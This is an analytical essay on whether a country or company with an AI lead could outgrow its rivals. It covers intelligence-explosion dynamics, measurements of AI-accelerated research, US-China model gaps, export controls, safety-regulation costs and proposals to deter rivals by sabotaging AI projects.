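*ratio of leader to follower = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)*

| How fast both countries grow | Time lag | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
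|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (doubling in about 23 years) | 10 years | about 1.3 to 1 |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 2 to 1 |
| Doubling every month | 1 year | 4,096 to 1 |

The formula works for anything that grows steadily, including the number of robots a country has or the quality of its AI. But it doesn't show how long the lag will be. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, the ratio stays the same. With monthly doubling, for example, a 13-day lag gives the same 1.3 to 1 ratio as a ten-year lag at today's growth rates. Anyone who expects a small lead to become overwhelming therefore has to explain why growth would speed up more than copying.

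### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He assumes that AI can do all intellectual work and robots can do all physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to build still more workers. Growth would be fast and would keep getting faster.

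Davidson describes this with the equation *Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*. Here *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.01 and the two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the equation gives these results:

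| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

The follower reaches an output of 2 in year 50, so it is always exactly 50 years behind the leader, but the leader's output grows by an increasing amount over that lag. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period before growth runs into some limit. Davidson also gives a less extreme example, in which a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

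Davidson then considers four objections, one of which is that the equation treats each country as if it were alone. Because countries trade, the size of a whole trading bloc affects how fast its members grow. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with the rest, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others on its own. Davidson thinks AI could raise a country's share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72% of the total.

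Britain is a weak precedent for this, because its share of world output started at 1% and took four centuries to reach 8%. Davidson's alternative is a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which by his figures already has about 50.5% of world output. That majority depends on converting currencies at market rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the bloc's share is well under half.

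Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that ending trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might not even have to stop trading, because a believable threat to do so could get it a favourable trade deal. But he assumes every country would lose the same proportion of its output. If the leader could no longer get chip-making machines, it might lose the growth that made its threat believable.

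Davidson takes the objection about copying more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. In 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with a graph showing that the model performed better with more time to think. Davidson says even this announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use.

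Profit is another reason to expect copying. Even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. An American AI company could make a lot of money by showing a German manufacturer how to build robots in its existing factories. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the United States poorer for a while. Davidson thinks a government might do so if a small group had seized power in a coup, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

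Davidson's last objection is that a bloc that outgrows its rivals could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may prefer not to start. He answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second answer is better, since allies may find they have less in common once their rivals no longer matter.

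He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would work.

Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead last by claiming resources in space, even if growth stopped accelerating. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The leading country could claim most of the rest, along with the solar system's raw materials, and keep them after its rivals had caught up in technology. If it could claim only a share equal to its share of world output, its lead would become permanent but no larger. The lead would grow only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries would have a strong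 reason to stop it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, although a treaty might not restrain a country that powerful.

Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out military force. This is a serious gap in an argument about world domination, because a larger economy does not always bring control over a smaller one. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it. To control Russia, even a much richer country would need a defence against those weapons.

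### Would copying keep up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed with Davidson about copying. Human engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a product and start producing their own. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than usual, a copy that took one year to make would be a century of normal progress behind. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, because once AIs did the research, few people would know the important secrets and a foreign spy could not get a job in the laboratory.

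Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well. He saw no clear reason why AI should help inventors more than copiers, who start with useful clues such as the product itself. The two men were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind one country with superintelligence and others that relied on human engineers. Davidson assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, which they had either built or bought from an American company.

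Kokotajlo then argued that being only slightly behind could be nearly as bad as having no AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a project six months behind the leader would sometimes do research about 100 times more slowly than the leader. Davidson accepted that a country using the second-best AI might be unable to catch up. But he expected AI software to approach its limits eventually, which would let other countries get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader needed many more years to build its new factories and robots, those countries would still have time to compete. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would own more than half of the machinery that mattered.

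How much a small lead matters depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. A six-month lead means having 64 times as many factories and robots as a rival if they double every month, but only 1.4 times as many if they double every year. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI matches people at all intellectual work, although he later thought much faster doubling was plausible after an intelligence explosion.

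Davidson made a similar calculation for a single company. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before its rivals matched its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to exceed that in time. If it doubled every year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion of machinery after nine months. Davidson thought it was unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a company would outgrow the rest of the world.

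Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for a leader that keeps its best AI for itself. AI companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, but they also compete for customers. If they sell a system within a few months of first using it, and progress is only moderately fast, competition spreads the technology. If several years' worth of progress happened in those months, the systems on sale would be far behind the ones companies were using internally.

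### Three types of intelligence explosion

Growth this fast would probably begin in AI research. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought distinguish three types of intelligence explosion, according to how much of the work of making better AI has become part of the feedback loop:

| Type | What AI improves | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training, since new software is usable almost at once |
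| AI technology | Software and chip designs | Manufacturing the new chips |
| Full stack | Software, chip designs and the number of chips | Building factories and power stations |

The type of explosion would affect who gained from it. A software explosion could happen within one company's existing data centres, so it would favour whoever already had the best models and the most chips. A full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and electricity, which would give more influence to manufacturing countries such as China.

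In August 2025 Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated how large a software explosion would be once AI could do all AI research. They thought there was about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They based these guesses on how much automation would speed up research at first, how quickly further improvements would get harder to find, and how far software was from its limits.

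Whether three or ten years of progress happen in one year matters a great deal to a country trying to catch up. By one common estimate, better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a six-month lead in software is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many chips. If three years of progress happened in one, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having about 5 times as many chips, which a determined rival might manage to buy. If ten years of progress happened in one, it would be equivalent to having 243 times as many, which the rival could not buy.

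Whether progress would accelerate depends on the return to research, which economists call *r*. It is the percentage gain in software efficiency when research effort grows by 1%. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is 0.5, each gain is about half the last and progress fades. If *r* is 1.5, a 10% increase in the AI workforce leads to another of about 15%, then 22.5%, and progress accelerates.

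*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

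AI does not yet do all the research, so each improvement would have to contribute more to start an explosion today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure is uncertain but has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

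### What could slow the explosion down

**Diminishing returns.** In farming, drug development and computer chips, researchers have had to work harder and harder to sustain the same rate of progress, because they find the easiest improvements first. AI software has the same problem. The estimates of *r* suggest only that, once AI does all the research, the AI workforce could grow fast enough to overcome it. These estimates rely on little data and come from a period when companies were buying many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power. If *r* fell below 1 as software improved, the explosion would end.

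It might also end when AI has improved only part of the process. For example, if the code that runs a model already gets half of the possible performance from a chip, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause spurts of growth, some of which will stop when the parts that are easy to improve no longer limit progress.

**Limited computing power.** AI systems that do research have to test their ideas on chips, and a million of them might have to wait for the same chips that a thousand people use now. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

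Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In their main model, extra researchers can, so limited computing power need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In their other model, experiments have to get larger as the best AI systems do, and extra researchers are almost useless without more chips. Both models use the same data, so the answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large AI systems.

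Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and that AI might find better ways to do so. This is plausible, but relying on it would be risky because a small experiment cannot reveal a problem that appears only in large systems. If large experiments remain necessary, the country with the most chips will have an advantage that better software cannot easily remove.

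Training time could limit how quickly a company widens its lead, because training a leading model can take three months or more. A company that needed a full training run for each generation could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. If each generation brought as much progress as a whole year does now, the company would make four years of progress in one, which is very fast but much slower than a takeoff in days. Companies can reduce the delay by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but no one knows by how much.

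Any task that still needs people can slow down the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways AI might improve. If AI only comes to need less computing power, it does its existing tasks faster, but the tasks that people do limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the same chips have to be spread over more work. In the model, an intelligence explosion is much easier if both improvements happen together. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is.

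A shortage of data could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for real experiments.

As Davidson acknowledges, most economists doubt that AI would greatly speed up economic growth, even if it could do all intellectual work. History supports their doubt, since American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1870s, and electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise that rate. Economists also worry about bottlenecks outside the laboratory. If a building takes 100 days to finish and AI removes 90 of them, the work goes ten times faster, but no further improvement in AI will help until it can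 shorten the other ten.

Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that AI and robots can do everything, so he and these economists disagree largely about whether some essential work would remain for people. Some well-known pessimistic forecasts do not address Davidson's argument. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, but he was considering tasks that the AI of that time could help with, not an economy in which machines build more machines. Land, energy and raw materials could still limit growth in such an economy.

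### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their work. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

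OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

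An agent's eight hours may produce much more or much less than a person's, so this does not mean that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff. People also still direct the work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene at least once, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become a bottleneck, and computing power may too.

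Asking employees how much faster AI makes them is unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. There is also no agreed way to calculate how much AI progress speeds up when employees work faster. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need to work about forty times as fast, ten times the speed-up it had observed, before AI progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that about five times as fast would be enough.

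To measure progress more directly, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far from outside the companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

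METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication, saying that it could help competitors.

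AI progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024. It coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which people developed before agents could do much of the work. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the newer speed-up appears to come on top of the earlier one. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

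Doubling the previous pace is a large change for a research laboratory, but Davidson's argument involves much larger ones. If software efficiency also improved twice as fast, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having three times as many chips instead of 1.7 times, a gap that a rival could still hope to close. The lead would become much harder to overcome if the pace kept doubling, and outsiders might not notice in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

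AI abilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

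Much of this progress is on tasks with clear answers. In November, Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index. Cunningham and colleagues explain how both results could continue. AI might keep getting better at the narrow skills that improve AI, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at the broad skills that most of the economy needs. A country that led in such AI could rapidly extend its lead in software and mathematics, and perhaps in hacking, while its economy grew at almost the same rate as its rivals'.

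## What rivals can do about an AI lead

Between 2023 and 2025, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. That is a very short lead by the standards of steam engines or cars, and it stayed short even though American companies had far more computing power. It could grow if the United States blocked the ways Chinese companies catch up, or if AI research sped up more than copying did. A country that cannot copy the leader may also try to stop it.

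### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to work out how long Chinese models take to match each level American models have reached. It also compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has made its own estimate for open-weight models.

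Other organisations compare test scores instead of dates. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports figures from Stanford University, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Gap | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI, then CAISI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 (2023–25) | 8 months (April 2026) |
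| Open-weight models behind closed ones (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months on average (January to May 2026) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones (AI Security Institute) | 6–10 months (start of 2025) | 4–7 months (by mid-2026) |
| Top Chinese model's score below top American one's (Stanford) | 17.5–31.6 points (May 2023) | 2.7% (March 2026) |
| The same (Bloomberg Intelligence) | about 15% (early 2026) | about 3% (autumn 2026) |

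The lead has changed fairly little when measured in months, but the gap in test scores has almost disappeared. One reason is that test scores have a ceiling. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 78% and 44%. An average that included many easy tests would make the two models look almost equal.

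CAISI deals with this with a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points on its ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

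DeepSeek's own results made its model look only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and included two that developers could not have trained on. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but DeepSeek had at least as much reason to choose flattering tests.

A gap in months also depends on how an evaluator treats the time between releases, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American score is 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 108 in September. It beats the January model, from eight months earlier, but not the July model, from two months earlier. If American progress followed a straight line, the best score would have reached 108 in late May, so the gap would be a little over three months. CAISI fits such lines. Epoch AI counts an open-weight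 model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better than the closed one. If Epoch required a higher score instead, the latest gap would be six months rather than four.

The biggest challenge to these estimates came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the best models at hacking, which matters more to national power than web design (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).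 In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the overall gap at four months or more, and his best guess was six.

Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now". METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before. If the same is true of American models in general, a six-month lead in 2026 represents almost as much progress as a one-year lead did in 2024. The lead could therefore get shorter in months while the difference in ability grows. The difference could also be larger than it looks, because companies do not always release their best models.

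### How followers catch up

Much of what a follower needs is public. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek also published R1's method, so other companies could use it. The leading American companies now publish less about how they train their models, but rivals can still learn a lot from an announcement, as Davidson argued about o1.

Open weights save rivals work, because a company can adapt a finished model without paying for the original training. The best open-weight models now come from China, so American companies can copy Chinese models too. A country with no leading AI company can also use these models. If it has the chips to run them, it trails the United States by about as long as open-weight models trail closed ones.

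In *distillation*, a developer sends a large number of questions to a more capable model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using distillation in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic says unauthorised distillation is helping Chinese companies close the gap, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

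Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it competes with these companies, but their difficulties support the claim. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Chinese company Z.AI is late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size.

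Hiring spreads knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer who helped train a leading model knows which methods failed and can take that knowledge to a new employer. But China no longer depends on people returning from America. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

Theft could have the most sudden effect, because a model's weights are a computer file and a spy who copied them would have a finished system at once. The thief would still need chips to run it, and would fall behind again unless he could also improve it. Spies can also steal methods. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about its AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

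This copying saves a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, with about a sixteenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 150. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but a follower plausibly needs less computing power because the leader has already run the experiments that failed.

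Copying also affects how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities China has developed itself from those it has obtained through American chips, models and research. Suppose China is seven months behind and America stops improving its models. If China made all its progress by itself, it would catch up in seven months. If half its progress came from copying America, it would take at least 14 months, because there would be less and less left to copy. America would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down than the gap in months suggests. If American companies also became better at blocking distillation, they could slow down for longer before China caught up.

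### Chips and export controls

Advanced chips are much harder to copy than ideas. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 and has mostly tightened the rules since. But in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

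Chinese companies have got around the ban by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A new American rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how it works:

- **Remote use.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny amount compared with what a leading model needs.
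- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Smuggling routes.** Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

The rule also cancels most of a January 2025 plan for worldwide controls, including export controls on model weights. The US government is therefore concentrating on the chips that a rival needs and leaving AI companies to protect their models.

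The new rule could widen the gap. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Z.AI's delayed flagship could slip into 2027 for the same reason. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the companies may find other suppliers. China's own chips are a partial substitute. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily that many of these chips use different software, so developers spend extra time adapting their models.

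How well American chip controls work also depends on politics, so China can weaken them without copying anything. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China can do a lot of damage if relations break down, because it refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. When it restricted exports of some of them in 2025, car factories abroad had to stop work.

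### Safety rules compared with chip sales

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), Scott Alexander compared the effects of chip sales and safety rules. He estimated that America's tenfold advantage in computing power was worth a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated the cost of the safety bills under discussion, which would mainly require the largest companies to publish safety plans, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. The tests might cost $25 million, about 0.1% of what he expected the next leading model to cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for likely future rules, such as outside audits. With the combined 2% cost, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times as large.

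Chip sales could make far more difference. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if America sold China advanced chips freely.

If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, these ratios can be converted into time:

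| Change | Approximate loss of lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 20% | 1–2 months |
| Chip sales cut a tenfold advantage to twofold | 8–17 months |

So Alexander's conclusion would hold even if he had underestimated the cost of safety rules by a factor of ten. But his conversion is rough. It predicts a lead of at least a year, while Epoch AI and CAISI measure seven or eight months. Copying probably explains much of the difference.

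The investor and writer Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that rules slow an organisation much more than their direct cost would suggest. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Talented young engineers may also avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. A commenter who knows many AI researchers disagreed, saying that most of them want to build AI carefully and that many had moved to Anthropic.

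Krishnan's point about delay is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate its size, and Alexander had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for it. The objection is much stronger against rules that Alexander did not consider, such as a mandatory two-month wait before releasing a model, which would delay companies even if it added little to their expenses.

Krishnan also argues that the answer depends on what kind of future people expect. He lists five uncertainties, including the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, each with four possible values, which gives 1,024 combinations. If AI starts improving itself while China is close behind, every month could matter. If AI improves gradually, losing would leave America in Europe's position, which he thinks would not be so bad. But a month of safety work could also matter most in the fast case, so this argument alone does not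 favour fewer rules.

### Is China running the same race?

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He thinks Chinese leaders expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they hope to stay only one or two years behind in models by smuggling chips and copying research, and to win by using AI more widely. America might have the equivalent of GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre, while China has the equivalent of GPT-6 running factories and piloting drones.

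There is good evidence that China is strong in AI applications. According to The Next Web, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, although American private investment in AI is 23 times as large as China's. Chinese models are also popular with developers. In the 30 days to early October 2026, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

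Which strategy is better depends on how much the best model adds to productivity. Suppose America's best AI makes work 30% more productive and people use it for a fifth of all work. America's economy then gains 6%. If China's best AI makes work only 20% more productive but people use it for two fifths of all work, China gains 8%. Jeffrey Ding's theory of technological diffusion would predict this outcome. But if America's AI tripled the productivity of any work it helped with, America would gain 40%, even with its narrower use. China's strategy is therefore sensible if AI is an ordinary technology, and risky if a small lead in models could become a very large one.

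Krishnan doubts that China will keep to this strategy. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved large amounts of money quickly when it saw an opportunity. China already leads in electric cars and solar panels, so it is more than an imitator. If Beijing changed its strategy, it could also build on existing work. CAISI noted in its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the frontier.

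### Sabotaging the leader

A country that expected to lose could also attack the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose using this threat to keep the peace. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

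Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger, so other countries have a reason to sabotage the project either way. They could begin by spying on it, then use insiders or hackers to spoil its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter each country from a bid for dominance. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would provoke such attacks. They want governments to make clear what would trigger an attack, and to keep data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

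In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government might miss an AI breakthrough or attack a project that was no threat. A software explosion would be especially hard to see because it could happen inside existing data centres. METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, was still very uncertain how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

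Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that it would also be hard to know whether sabotage had worked. The leader could keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume training within weeks. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence gives each side a reason to wait, because whoever attacks first will suffer retaliation. Under the proposal to sabotage AI projects, a country has to attack before its rival succeeds, so a mistaken fear could start a war.

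Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. Around 2010, a computer virus that experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued. Governments have been much more cautious with stronger countries. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Today both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so either is much more likely to hack the other's AI projects than to bomb them. A three-month delay to the leader could still be very valuable to a country only six months behind.

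### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Nuclear arsenals also limit what a country could do with a lead in AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025 and that Russia had more than 4,000 available for use. To dictate to either rival, the country with the lead would need to destroy nearly all of that rival's warheads before they could be launched, and intercept the rest.

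If the leader attacked China first, destroyed 90% of its 600 warheads and then shot down 90% of the rest, six would still get through, enough to kill millions of people. The attack and the defence would each have to be about 96% effective before the expected number of warheads getting through fell below one. The leader could not rehearse such an attack, and would have to trust systems that nobody had used in a real war.

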